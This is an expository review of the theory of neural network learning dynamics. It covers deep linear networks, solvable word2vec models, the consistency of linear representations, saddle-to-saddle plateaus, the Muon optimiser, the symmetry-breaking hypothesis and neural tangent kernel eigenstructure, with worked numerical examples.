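Starting exactly in the aligned set requires knowing the modes beforehand. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (Yaras, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to start in an invariant subspace without looking at the data, which is to set each weight matrix to a small number ε times an orthogonal matrix. Such a matrix stretches every direction equally, so we can choose coordinates to suit the data afterwards.

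The theorem covers linear networks of width d with any number of layers L ≥ 2. It assumes whitened inputs, full-batch gradient descent and, in its main case, equal numbers of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs. If Σ has only r non-zero singular values and 2r is less than d, every weight matrix splits into two blocks in suitable fixed coordinates. All the learning takes place in a 2r × 2r block, while the other block is a single number ρ times the identity matrix and so scales the remaining d − 2r directions equally. In a network of width 1,000 with a target of rank 5, each matrix learns in ten dimensions and only scales the other 990 by ρ, even though every individual weight may change. Unlike many results on linear networks, the theorem holds for finite step sizes.

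The factor of two comes from two conditions, each of which rules out at most r dimensions. An input direction stays out of the learning if the target sends it to zero and the initial network sends it to an output direction that the target never uses. For the directions that remain, the network only has to learn to remove its own small initial output.

That removal is slow. At each step, gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ multiplies ρ by

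1 − ηλ − ηρ^(2(L−1))

With three layers, ε = 0.1, η = 0.1 and no weight decay, ρ shrinks by one part in 100,000 in the first step and by about 1% in a thousand steps. The remaining ρ hardly affects the output, because the leftover directions pass through all three layers and contribute only ρ³, or 0.001. With λ = 0.01, a thousand steps reduce ρ to about 37% of its original value, and it continues towards zero. Learning is confined to the 2r dimensions even without weight decay, but weight decay removes what lies outside them, so the final matrices themselves have low rank.

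A second case of the theorem covers networks with few outputs. If a linear classifier has ten classes, learning in every layer but the last takes place in 20 dimensions, however wide the network is. Without weight decay, ρ doesn't change in this case.

To check that the other directions don't matter, Yaras and colleagues trained only the small blocks, for a 1,000 × 1,000 target of rank 5. With three layers, this reduces the number of trainable weights from 3 million to 300. The compressed network closely followed the path of the full one and finished about ten times sooner. In related experiments, a network that was narrow from the start needed more steps than a compressed wide network.

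In those related experiments, Yaras and colleagues gave the network only 20% of the entries of the target matrix and trained it to fill in the rest. A low-rank matrix with most of its entries missing no longer looks low-rank, so the theorem does not apply, and the learning subspace turns during training. When they held the subspace fixed, the compressed network drifted away from the full one late in training, and its error on the missing entries stayed fairly high. Letting the subspace move at a hundredth of the normal learning rate corrected both problems. Yaras and colleagues believe that their result extends to Adam, but they do not prove it. Nonlinear networks also often move in few dimensions, but usually no theorem guarantees it.

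The law of parsimony uses a single number, r, to predict how much of a network will change, but we need the modes themselves to predict what the network will learn.

### Word vectors from Wikipedia

Word2vec, an algorithm from 2013, represents each word by a list of numbers, called its embedding. It slides a window along a text and adjusts the embeddings so that words appearing together have a large inner product (the sum of the products of their matching entries). It also draws random pairs of words and lowers their inner products. Words used in similar ways end up with similar embeddings. Some relations between words become directions, so the embeddings give king − man + woman close to queen.

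Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, made two changes that turn this into a solvable problem. They replaced the loss with an approximation that is accurate when the embeddings are small, and they reweighted the word pairs so that common words don't dominate. They also gave each word one embedding, where standard word2vec has two. With W as the table of embeddings, the loss then equals a constant plus a multiple of the squared difference between WWᵀ and a target matrix M. Apart from optional weights, the entry of M for words i and j is

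(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur together, and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would by chance. The entry is 0 for words that co-occur as often as chance predicts, 1 for words that co-occur three times as often, and −2 for words that never co-occur. An older measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), is the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ. The two measures are close for most pairs (at three times chance, PMI is ln 3, or about 1.1), but PMI goes to minus infinity for words that never co-occur.

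M plays the role that Σ played before. If λ is one of M's largest eigenvalues, the strength u of the corresponding mode follows du/dt = u(λ − u), which is the earlier equation on a slower time scale. The embeddings grow along one orthogonal eigenvector of M after another until they have used all their dimensions. Karkada and colleagues show this for embeddings that start aligned with M. They then argue that embeddings that start tiny and random behave the same way, because their directions align while the strengths are still near zero. They call this argument a derivation and expect that others can make it rigorous.

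The experiments used the 1.58 million English Wikipedia articles, as of November 2023, that had at least 500 words, for a total of 2 billion words. The vocabulary was the 10,000 most frequent words, each with a 200-dimensional embedding. Training used random batches, finite steps and starting weights that were not tiny, all of which depart from the theory. The growth curves of the solvable model still matched the predictions closely, including their timing. The curves of real word2vec were similar but less clean, with some mixing between modes. In a separate experiment on 41 million words of other text, changing the loss made almost no difference to the early dynamics, and the clean separation between modes came from the reweighting.

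The final embeddings performed about equally well on three standard tests. The first measures the share of analogies completed correctly, and the other two measure correlation with people's rankings of word pairs by similarity.

| Method | Google analogies | MEN similarity | WordSim353 similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Solvable model, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
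| M, factored without training | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| PMI with negative entries set to zero, factored | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| PMI, factored | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

Both models learned the same top three topics in the same order. The words closest to the first direction were names such as Jones, Scott and David, which are typical of biographies. The second direction was about government (council, national, republic), and the third was about geography (located, adjacent, bay). Later directions were about warfare and Britain. By the hundredth direction, the nearest words ("doctor", "bar", "lives", "disc" and "oregon") had no obvious theme.

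### How much of this is a forecast?

Before training starts, we can count word pairs, build M, calculate its eigenvectors and find the words that score highest on each. This predicts which topics will appear during training, in what order and when. These predictions are far more specific than any that follow from identical neurons or conserved quantities.

But computing the forecast for word embeddings amounts to solving the task. Building and factoring M took about ten minutes on a home graphics card and gave embeddings as good as the ones that took hours to train, so the prediction can replace the training run. This shortcut exists because the whole task depends on a table of word pairs. We would like forecasts for models that have no such shortcut.

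The forecast is also vaguer for abilities, because no single mode accounts for the ability to complete analogies. Karkada and colleagues found that the difference between a verb's past tense and its "-ing" form lies mostly in a handful of strong modes, many of which concern history or change over time. As training adds modes, the direction of this difference that verbs share first becomes clearer and then noisier, because later modes add variation unrelated to tense. The direction's maximum clarity roughly predicts how well the model completes that type of analogy.

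The theory gives developers limited control over training. Stopping early or using fewer dimensions removes topics from the bottom of the list, but it can't remove the second topic and keep the third. To do that, a developer would have to change the data, which may take more than deleting the obvious passages. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied why the twelve months form a circle in embedding space. How often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Because of this symmetry, the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table are waves, and the slowest waves, which trace out the circle, are the strongest.

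They then erased every co-occurrence of two months from a table of 25,000 Wikipedia words. In the resulting 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", which has other meanings). Other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", carry enough information to recover the months' arrangement. The erasure removed only 144 entries, while the strength of the seasonal mode grows with the number of seasonal words. A filter that removes direct statements about a subject could fail in the same way if much of the remaining vocabulary is correlated with that subject.

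### When a concept has a consistent direction

Many methods for monitoring and steering language models assume that a concept corresponds to one direction in the model's internal state. A linear probe, for example, is a classifier that looks for such a direction, and it is useful only if the direction stays roughly the same in new contexts. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) worked out how this consistency develops in a linear network.

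Their data have two concepts, shape and colour, which give red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. The difference between squares and circles defines a shape direction, which we can measure separately for red and blue items. The alignment is the cosine of the angle between these two directions. It is 1 if they are parallel, and a probe trained to detect shape on red items is then most likely to work on blue ones.

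Two modes determine the alignment. The shape mode separates squares from circles, and the interaction mode separates red squares and blue circles from the other two classes. If r is the interaction mode's strength divided by the shape mode's, the alignment is (1 − r)/(1 + r). Yang and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer, r ends at the geometric mean of its values in the inputs and in the targets. If r is 0.25 in the inputs and 0.04 in the targets, it ends at √(0.25 × 0.04) = 0.1, for an alignment of 0.82. With three hidden layers, the final alignment would be 0.88, because depth gives the targets more weight.

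How the alignment reaches that value depends on the size of the starting weights. In typical data the shape mode grows faster than the interaction mode. If both start tiny, the shape mode becomes large while the interaction mode is still negligible, and the alignment comes close to 1. It stays there for a time that grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the starting size, then falls as the interaction mode catches up. With large starting weights, the alignment never rises above its final value. So in this model, a developer who wanted concept directions that transfer well could use small starting weights and stop training early.

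The exact solutions assume symmetric data and an output layer that is always at its optimum, and they change when the network is nonlinear. With ReLU, the final alignment depends more on the inputs and less on the targets, so clean labels no longer guarantee a consistent direction. Yang and colleagues tested the qualitative predictions on small convolutional networks that classified pictures of coloured shapes, using 20 random starts. As predicted, larger starting weights lowered the peak alignment, and extra depth raised the final alignment.

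They also prove that, in very wide two-layer networks, common nonlinearities weaken alignment between a layer's input and its output. They tested this in Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, by replacing one nonlinearity with the identity and comparing concept directions across 18 sets of translated word pairs. Alignment improved in all 18 sets, and probes transferred at least as well in 17, with an average gain of about one percentage point. The experiment used an already trained model, so it does not test the predictions about how alignment changes during training.

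### From word pairs to transformers

Word2vec learns from pairs of words. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything before it, so the corresponding table has a column for every context that might occur. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, analyse a table that records which words ever follow which contexts. In a small example with animals and plants, the table's strongest mode separates animals from plants, and the next separates mammals from other animals. They use the solution by Saxe and colleagues to show that stronger modes develop first. This result assumes a squared-error loss and a separate, freely adjustable vector for each context. A transformer computes all these vectors with shared weights, so it can't adjust one context's vector without affecting others.

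Obstacles remain even without attention. *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* (2026) studies models that predict the next token using only two tables of embeddings, with fewer dimensions than there are tokens. The loss of these models is still nonconvex because the two tables train together. The optimiser is another obstacle, because the modes in this section are combinations of many weights, and AdamW doesn't generally keep such combinations separate.

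Pair statistics may still predict the early part of a transformer's training. In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) studied embeddings that start smaller than usual. At first, these embeddings reflect only how each token relates to the answer, regardless of context. Later they also reflect statistics that involve one, two or more context tokens. The reason is similar to the one for deep linear networks. Each additional context token multiplies a statistic's contribution to the gradient by another small embedding, so the contribution stays negligible until the embeddings have grown. In a model that learned addition, the number embeddings first formed a smooth curve in numerical order and later also separated into odd and even. Yao and colleagues report a similar progression in a real language-model run. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific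 Computation* (2026) also cites analytical work in which averages over the whole corpus drive the early stages of transformer learning, but notes that most theories linking such averages to the geometry of embeddings describe a static result in simple models.

Timing is also harder to define in a transformer. In the linear network, a mode is learned to the extent that it shows in the output. *Learning to Read Out* gives an example from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B's training. Given the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the model scored "is" above "are". When the researchers converted the same internal state into word scores with the output matrix from the end of training, "are" scored higher. In tests of this kind of grammar, simple probes could detect whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's answers reflected it. The researchers also trained small models that differed only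 in the learning rate of the output matrix. A higher rate closed the gap between the internal state and the answers sooner, with little effect on the final loss. A forecast that a transformer will learn something by a certain step could therefore be right about its internal state but wrong about its answers.

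## Learning one unit at a time

Deep linear networks learn one mode after another, so their loss falls in steps, with long plateaus between short drops. Many nonlinear networks have loss curves of the same shape, although their learning doesn't split into modes. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) explain the steps with saddles and invariant manifolds. In their account, a network on a plateau computes a function that a narrower network could compute, and each drop adds one or a few units.

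A unit here is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides across an image) or an attention head. Its incoming weights determine what it computes from the input, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the layer's output. Zhang and colleagues call a function simple if a few units can compute it, so they measure complexity by effective width.

### Saddles from narrower networks

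The loss of the two-weight network a·w·x, with input 1 and target 2, has a saddle at w = a = 0. Both slopes are zero there because each contains the other weight as a factor. Moving to w = a = 0.1 lowers the loss from 2 to 1.98, while moving to w = 0.1 and a = −0.1 raises it to 2.02. Gradient descent stays at the saddle if it starts exactly there and moves away slowly if it starts nearby.

Wider networks also have saddles that come from narrower networks. Suppose we train a network with one hidden neuron, a·σ(wx), until its gradient is zero, and it ends with a = 3 but still fits the data badly. We can build a network with two neurons by giving both the same w and splitting the 3 into outgoing weights of 1 and 2. This network has the same output and therefore the same errors. The slope for each outgoing weight is the same as in the narrow network, and the slopes for the incoming weights are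 a third and two thirds of the narrow network's slope, so all of them are zero. Gradient descent makes no progress from here, even though the wider network could fit the data better.

Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari discovered this construction in 2000, along with the simpler one of adding a silent neuron. Under mild conditions, the resulting points are saddles, not minima. Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to kernels and attention heads, and add two constructions for units with special properties. These additions matter because the saddles that training visited in their simulations had silent, proportional or linearly dependent units, and never the split copies in the example above. We can repeat these constructions to find saddles of effective width 0, 1, 2 and so on inside any wide network.

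### Manifolds that connect the saddles

Gradient flow preserves four relations between units. Each one makes the network equivalent to a network with one unit fewer.

| Relation | Property the unit must have | How to remove a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal: two units have the same weights | None | Delete one and double the other's outgoing weights |
| Zero: a unit has zero outgoing weights, and its incoming weights make its output zero | Some incoming weights give zero output for every input | Delete it |
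| Proportional: one unit's weights are γ times another's | Multiplying the incoming weights by γ multiplies the output by γ (for ReLU, γ cannot be negative) | Delete it and multiply the other's outgoing weights by 1 + γ² |
| Linearly dependent: one unit's weights are a weighted sum of other units' weights | The output is linear in the incoming weights | Delete it and adjust the others' outgoing weights |

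The equal and zero relations describe the identical and silent neurons from earlier, and are invariant because of symmetry. When two ReLU neurons are proportional, every slope of one is γ times the matching slope of the other, so their weights keep the same ratio. Adam breaks this relation when γ is not 1, because its first step moves the weights of both neurons by the same amount.

Training can move from one saddle to the next along these manifolds. At a saddle of effective width one, a small push that breaks exactly one relation moves the weights onto a manifold of effective width two. Gradient flow then stays on that manifold and lowers the loss until it approaches a point with zero gradient. If two units aren't enough to fit the data, this point is typically another saddle of the full network, and the process can repeat.

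A random push would normally break many relations at once, so Zhang and colleagues need to explain why training stays close to the narrow manifolds. They find different reasons for linear and quadratic units.

### Directions that grow at different speeds

When units are linear in their incoming weights, the data set the pace, through the early e^(st) growth along each mode that Saxe and colleagues found. If the weights start at around ε and the two strongest modes have strengths s₁ and s₂, then by the time the first mode's part reaches a size of about 1, everything else is no larger than roughly

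ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and strengths of 4 and 2, this is 0.001. All the units are then nearly multiples of one another, so the network is close to a manifold of effective width one and approaches the saddle on it. With strengths of 4 and 3.6, the remainder could be as large as 0.25, and the weights may pass far from the saddle. Near each saddle, the same separation of timescales applies to the modes the network hasn't learned yet.

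### Units that grow at different speeds

Linear attention is attention without the softmax function, which normally turns attention scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Each head contributes a product of value, key and query weights, so it is quadratic in its incoming weights, the keys and queries. Near zero, the growth rate of each weight contains the product of two others, so a head with larger weights grows faster, even relative to its size.

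The simplest equation of this type is dv/dt = v², with the solution

v(t) = 1 / (1/v(0) − t)

Suppose one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009. At t = 99, the first has reached 1/(100 − 99) = 1, and the second has reached 1/(111.1 − 99), or about 0.08. The first unit started 11% larger than the second and is now about 12 times larger. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the second would still be 90% of the first.

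In a real network, the first head stops growing once it has removed all the error it can. The other heads are still small, so the network is close to a manifold where only one head is active. Then the next head outgrows the rest in the same way. Zhang and colleagues derive this separation for the full early equations, assuming random Gaussian starting weights and a data matrix with both positive and negative eigenvalues. Their formula for each head's growth time depends only on the data and that head's starting weights, so in principle a developer could calculate before training which head will grow first.

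The two mechanisms also store each new component in different places. A linear network spreads it across all its neurons, while linear attention puts it in one head. Zhang and colleagues point out that networks with localised features are easier to prune. Removing the latest component would mean deleting one head in linear attention but editing every neuron in the linear network.

### Predictions about plateaus

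Zhang and colleagues first simulated six small two-layer networks on tasks that required two effective units. Four were linear and ReLU networks, each in a fully connected and a convolutional version, with 50 units and starting weights near 10⁻⁶. The other two, linear attention and a network of quadratic neurons, had 10 units and starting weights near 0.005. Learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.04. In all six, training stalled at a solution that one unit could express before it reached the full solution. The tasks were small, with at most 8,192 training examples, and the two ReLU networks trained on only two and four.

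They then used the theory to predict how the plateaus would change. To test the predictions, they compared a linear network and a linear attention model on targets with three components. The components' strengths were proportional to 1, 2^(−κ) and 3^(−κ) and summed to 1, so they were 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18 for κ = 1 and equal for κ = 0. The attention model had to infer a linear rule from about 32 example pairs in its prompt and apply it to a new input.

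Extra width should hardly affect the linear network, because its stages depend on the data. Extra width should shorten the plateaus in linear attention, because the starting sizes of many random heads lie closer together than those of a few. The simulations, which used κ = 1, matched both predictions.

Lowering κ, which brings the strengths in the data closer together, shortened the plateaus in both models. At κ = 0, where the strengths are equal, the 100-neuron linear network learned all three components together after one initial plateau. But the 25-head attention model still learned in steps because its heads started at different sizes.

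Larger random starting weights also shortened the plateaus, although at intermediate sizes the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex. But large weights don't always remove the steps. Zhang and colleagues started a linear network with large low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation, which places it near a narrow manifold but far from any saddle. As predicted, the loss first fell exponentially and then showed plateaus and drops. When the starting rank matched the rank the task required, the loss fell quickly with no plateau. A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a network is in the lazy regime.

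A test on MNIST comes closer to a forecast for real data. Zhang and colleagues trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to tell two digits apart, using batches of 64 images. In theory, the length of the linear network's second plateau depends on a singular value computed from the images and labels, and a smaller value means a longer plateau. The value is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 but 1.38 for 3 and 5, which look more alike. The measured plateaus approximately matched the theory, and each drop in the loss coincided with the growth of one singular value of the first layer's weights. However, the starting weights were around 10⁻⁶, much smaller than the 0.04 or so that a common rule gives for a layer with 784 inputs.

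### Where the theory stops

Large, independent random weights are almost certain to be far from every narrow manifold, so Zhang and colleagues don't generally expect them to produce steps. Small weights aren't enough to guarantee steps. A tanh neuron is nearly linear close to zero, so the neurons in a tanh network first align along one direction, as in a linear network. But proportional tanh neurons don't stay proportional as they grow, so training is no longer guided to a saddle of effective width one, and the theory can't predict what happens after the first drop.

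The saddles and manifolds exist in networks of any depth, but the analysis of growth covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic. Deeper networks also learned in steps in the simulations, but it is unclear which layers gain a unit at each step, which is a serious gap for transformers. So far, researchers have proved the whole path from saddle to saddle only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights, and only in the limit of tiny starting weights. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) explains that case using the structural invariant manifolds of Zhao and colleagues.

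Nobody has proved that the list of saddles and manifolds is complete for all these architectures, and particular datasets may create more. If the list of saddles were complete, developers monitoring training could infer from any true plateau that the network was computing something a narrower network could express.

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) gives a quantitative law for the length of the first plateau in deeper networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh and GELU, trained by gradient flow. The first r layers start with weights of size ε, and the rest start at ordinary size. The plateau's length does not depend on ε if r = 1, grows like log(1/ε) if r = 2, and grows like ε^(−(r − 2)) if r is 3 or more. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore doubles the plateau's length with two small layers, but multiplies it by 100 with three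 and by 10,000 with four. The length is also inversely proportional to the strength of the linear correlation between inputs and targets, which must not be zero.

To test the law, Rawal and DeWeese measured the escape time at the smallest ε for each r from 1 to 6, which fixed one unknown constant per r. They then predicted the times at the other values of ε, and these predictions closely matched the results across 12 random starts. They also prove that a network with a single output leaves the first saddle with all of the target's features growing together in fixed proportions, so a single drop in the loss can involve several features even when the length of the plateau is predictable.

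### A different optimiser can remove the steps

All of this assumes gradient descent. Muon, a newer optimiser, sets the non-zero singular values of each weight matrix's gradient to approximately 1, so every direction advances at about the same speed. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analyse a simplified version without momentum. This version learns all the modes of a linear network at the same time and finishes the weak ones first, the reverse of the usual order. In linear attention, under their assumptions about the starting weights, all heads grow together. Training is faster because it avoids the saddles.

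The order of learning can affect what a network ends up computing. Dragutinović and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences that move around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The transformer trained with SGD could also continue sequences with steps of −2, which were not in the training data, nearly as well as those with steps of 2. The one trained with Muon could not continue the −2 sequences well. The SGD-trained transformer relied more on one of its two attention heads than the Muon-trained one did.

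In another experiment, networks were trained on handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position indicated the label. SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel when the training pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was brighter, because the pixel was then the stronger feature and SGD learned it first. Predicting which feature a network will rely on would therefore require knowing both the optimiser and the relative strengths of the features.

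DeepSeek trained its V4 language model with Muon, so the theory for gradient descent may give the wrong order of learning for current models. Dragutinović and colleagues did not test this at large scale.

There is some evidence of stages in transformers trained by other methods. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), the heads all move towards the same dominant pattern before specialising one after another. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) found that small transformers on a plateau often have a partial solution, produce repetitive outputs and give different tokens nearly parallel internal states. The repetition and the parallel states also appear early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo. This resembles a network that has yet to use its full capacity, but parallel states don't show that its units are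 identical or silent, so they don't show that training is near one of these manifolds.

### Is symmetry breaking a general law?

A network gains effective width when its weights leave a symmetric state, for example when two identical neurons become different. Physicists call such a change symmetry breaking, and the reverse is restoration. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, propose that these two processes are the main cause of hierarchical learning in general. They divide the hypothesis into three claims:

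- Learning consists mostly of jumps between states with different amounts of symmetry.
- Training ends in a state whose symmetry matches the complexity of the target, so simple targets leave more units identical or silent.
- Networks need parameter symmetry to form abstract internal representations that ignore irrelevant detail.

For the first claim, Ziyin and colleagues trained a five-layer tanh network, with 64 neurons per layer, to imitate another network of the same design. They sorted the first layer's neurons by size, measured the distances between the 63 neighbouring pairs, and counted a symmetry as broken when a distance passed a threshold. The breaks coincided with the drops in the loss. But the network's weights started near zero, where all neurons are almost identical. The weights had to grow before the loss could fall, and growing weights also move neurons apart. So the timing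 would look similar even if symmetry breaking were a by-product of learning and not its cause.

Zhang and colleagues regard their work as a theoretical case for the hypothesis under certain conditions. Those conditions exclude tanh networks in general, so their theory cannot explain the tanh experiment. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) also describes a series of transitions in deep linear networks as symmetry breaking, but this supports the hypothesis only in a simple model.

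The evidence from larger models concerns the second and third claims. Ziyin and colleagues compared two image models trained on ImageNet, ViT-Base with about 80 million weights and ViT-Large with about 300 million, and found similar degrees of symmetry in their attention layers. They take this as a sign that the task limits complexity regardless of model size. But their measure counts a direction as symmetric when the query and key matrices are about equally strong along it. This includes directions where both strengths are zero, as in the symmetric state, and directions where both are large and about equal. Weight decay tends to balance the two matrices, so the models could score alike without having any unused directions.

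An experiment on ResNet-18 is more convincing because it removes the symmetry. Image classifiers often end training with nearly the same internal representation for every image in a class, which is called neural collapse. Ziyin and colleagues trained one ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and another whose parameter symmetries they had removed. The ordinary network collapsed, while the other kept clear differences between images of the same class. This is evidence that symmetry affects the final representation, at least with weight decay. The experiment doesn't test whether symmetry breaking causes sudden gains during training, and no comparable experiment on a large language model supports the hypothesis.

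Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that symmetry may be neither sufficient nor necessary. Most of their examples also need weight decay or noise, and some of the same effects can occur without symmetry. An outside test by Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025), *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*, had mixed results. They varied the weight symmetries of small networks that learned a transformation from physics, and found that networks that were too constrained or too complex generalised poorly.

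Rosner, Gross and colleagues (2026) report symmetry breaking in individual attention heads and even single nodes of language models in *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models*. They use the term for specialisation, in which a node comes to handle a limited set of tokens. This specialisation doesn't require the weights to pass near a symmetric state. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) cautions that neuron specialisation resembles symmetry breaking but leaves the network's exact permutation symmetry intact. It adds that whether there is a sharp transition depends on the model.

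## The neural tangent kernel and image data

Saddle-to-saddle learning needs small starting weights. At the other extreme, a very wide network can fit its data while each weight barely changes. Learning then splits into independent modes again, even in a nonlinear network. The modes come from a matrix called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. For some image datasets, we can estimate these modes from simple statistics of the images.

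### From one training step to a kernel

Let f(x) be a network's output on input x, and let g(x) be the gradient of that output, which lists how fast the output would rise with each weight. Let rⱼ be the error on training example xⱼ, meaning the output minus the target. If the loss is half the summed squared error, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

−η × (sum over j of rⱼ g(xⱼ))

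For a small step, the output on any input x changes by the inner product of g(x) with this list, which is

−η × (sum over j of K(x, xⱼ) rⱼ), where K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel. It is large for two inputs whose outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, so correcting one output also changes the other.

For the two-weight network a·w·x, K(x, x′) is (a² + w²)xx′. At w = 1 and a = 0.5, K(1, 1) is 1.25. With η = 0.1 and an error of −1.5, the formula predicts that the output will rise by 0.188. It actually rises by 0.199, because the gradients change during the step. The output for an input of 2, which is not in the training data, rises by twice as much. By the end of training, K(1, 1) has grown to about 4.07.

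### A separate rate for each pattern of errors

Suppose that K stays fixed. For m training examples, K is an m × m matrix, the errors form a list r, and gradient flow follows

dr/dt = −Kr

Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the training examples, such as "too high on cats and too low on dogs". The part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), independently of the other parts.

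Removing 99% of the error along an eigen-direction takes a time of ln(100)/λ, or about 4.6/λ. For eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.1, this is 0.46, 4.6 and 46 units of time. At t = 4.6, the error along the third direction is still 63% of its original size. This faster learning along directions with large eigenvalues is called spectral bias. If we know K and the targets, we can predict before training which patterns a run of a given length will learn.

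Unlike in a deep linear network, all these errors begin to shrink immediately, so the loss has no plateaus. When training takes finite steps, each one multiplies an error by 1 − ηλ. In our example, the learning rate η must stay below 0.2 or the error along the fastest direction will grow, which limits how much a higher learning rate can speed up learning along the slowest direction.

The kernel also determines the trained network's outputs on new inputs. The prediction for x is a weighted sum of the values K(x, xⱼ). Statisticians call this method kernel regression.

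### Matching directions in weight space

Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients g(xⱼ), with one row per example and one column per weight. Then K = JJᵀ, and the singular values of J are the square roots of K's eigenvalues. Each eigenvector of K with a non-zero eigenvalue λ is a pattern of outputs across the examples, and J pairs it with one direction in weight space. Moving the weights one unit along that direction changes the outputs by √λ along that pattern and does not change them along the others.

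If the error along a pattern starts at size e, gradient flow moves the weights along the matching direction by a distance of

(e/√λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

The weight directions therefore evolve separately too. For eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.1 and initial errors of 1, the weights move a total of 0.32, 1 and 3.2 along the corresponding directions, so fitting the slowest pattern also takes the largest change in the weights. If a pattern is missing from the initial errors, the weights never move along its partner direction. Any selection of these directions therefore gives an invariant subspace through the starting point. With m examples and one output per example, all movement stays within m dimensions, even if the network has a billion weights.

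These subspaces depend on the dataset, as in any model that is linear in its weights. In the earlier example with inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the non-zero eigenvalues were 3 and 1, and the faster weight direction was (1, 1). Including the example (1, 0) twice adds no new information, but it changes both modes. The eigenvalues become 3.62 and 1.38, and the faster direction becomes (1, 0.62). A developer who changes the mix of data therefore needs a new forecast, but can also use the mix to influence what the network learns first.

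### Lazy and feature-learning networks

The output of a wide network is a sum of many small contributions, so it can change a lot while each weight changes little. Simon and colleagues explain that whether training works this way depends on how the output is scaled. If the last layer's weights shrink like one over the square root of the width, the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays fixed, and training is "lazy". If they shrink like one over the width, the other weights must move further to compensate, and the network learns new internal features.

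The same choice exists at ordinary widths. In a simulation that Simon and colleagues reproduced, a 200-neuron network learned to imitate a three-neuron network. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 30, its weights hardly moved even though the loss fell. With a multiplier of 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the three target neurons. The two-weight network is also lazy when its layers start out very unequal, because its kernel then hardly changes.

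Proofs that the kernel stays nearly fixed have to avoid a circular argument. The kernel is stable if the weights move little, the weights move little if the errors shrink fast, and the errors shrink fast if the kernel is stable. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) resolves this for two-layer networks with smooth, bounded activation functions such as tanh, with a computer-checked proof. But for 16 training examples, the theorem requires between 2.5 and 5.4 quadrillion neurons, depending on the inputs. Much narrower networks may also be lazy, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

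### Predicting eigenvalues from image statistics

We could find the modes by computing K for every pair of training images, but 30,000 images already give 900 million entries. The resulting eigenvectors are also long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) propose a formula that needs only the kernel function and the images' covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. They call it the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess about the form of a solution).

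The formula applies to kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and their inner product, as the NTK of an infinitely wide fully connected network does. For inputs of typical length, such a kernel can be written as a power series:

K(x, x′) = c₀ + c₁(x·x′) + (c₂/2)(x·x′)² + …

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are the directions along which the images vary independently, at least to second order. Let γᵢ be the variance along direction i, and let zᵢ be an image's coordinate along it, rescaled to have variance 1. According to the ansatz, the kernel's eigenfunctions (eigen-directions defined for all possible inputs) are products of Hermite polynomials in these coordinates. The first few Hermite polynomials are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, up to scaling. A product with degree α₁ in z₁, α₂ in z₂ and so on has the eigenvalue

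λ = c_ℓ × γ₁^α₁ × γ₂^α₂ × …, where ℓ = α₁ + α₂ + …

The reason is clearest when each term of the series is much smaller than the one before. The strongest eigenfunction is then nearly constant, and the next is linear. The third comes from z², which has an average of 1 and so overlaps with the constant. Subtracting the overlap leaves z² − 1, and repeating this for higher powers gives the other Hermite polynomials.

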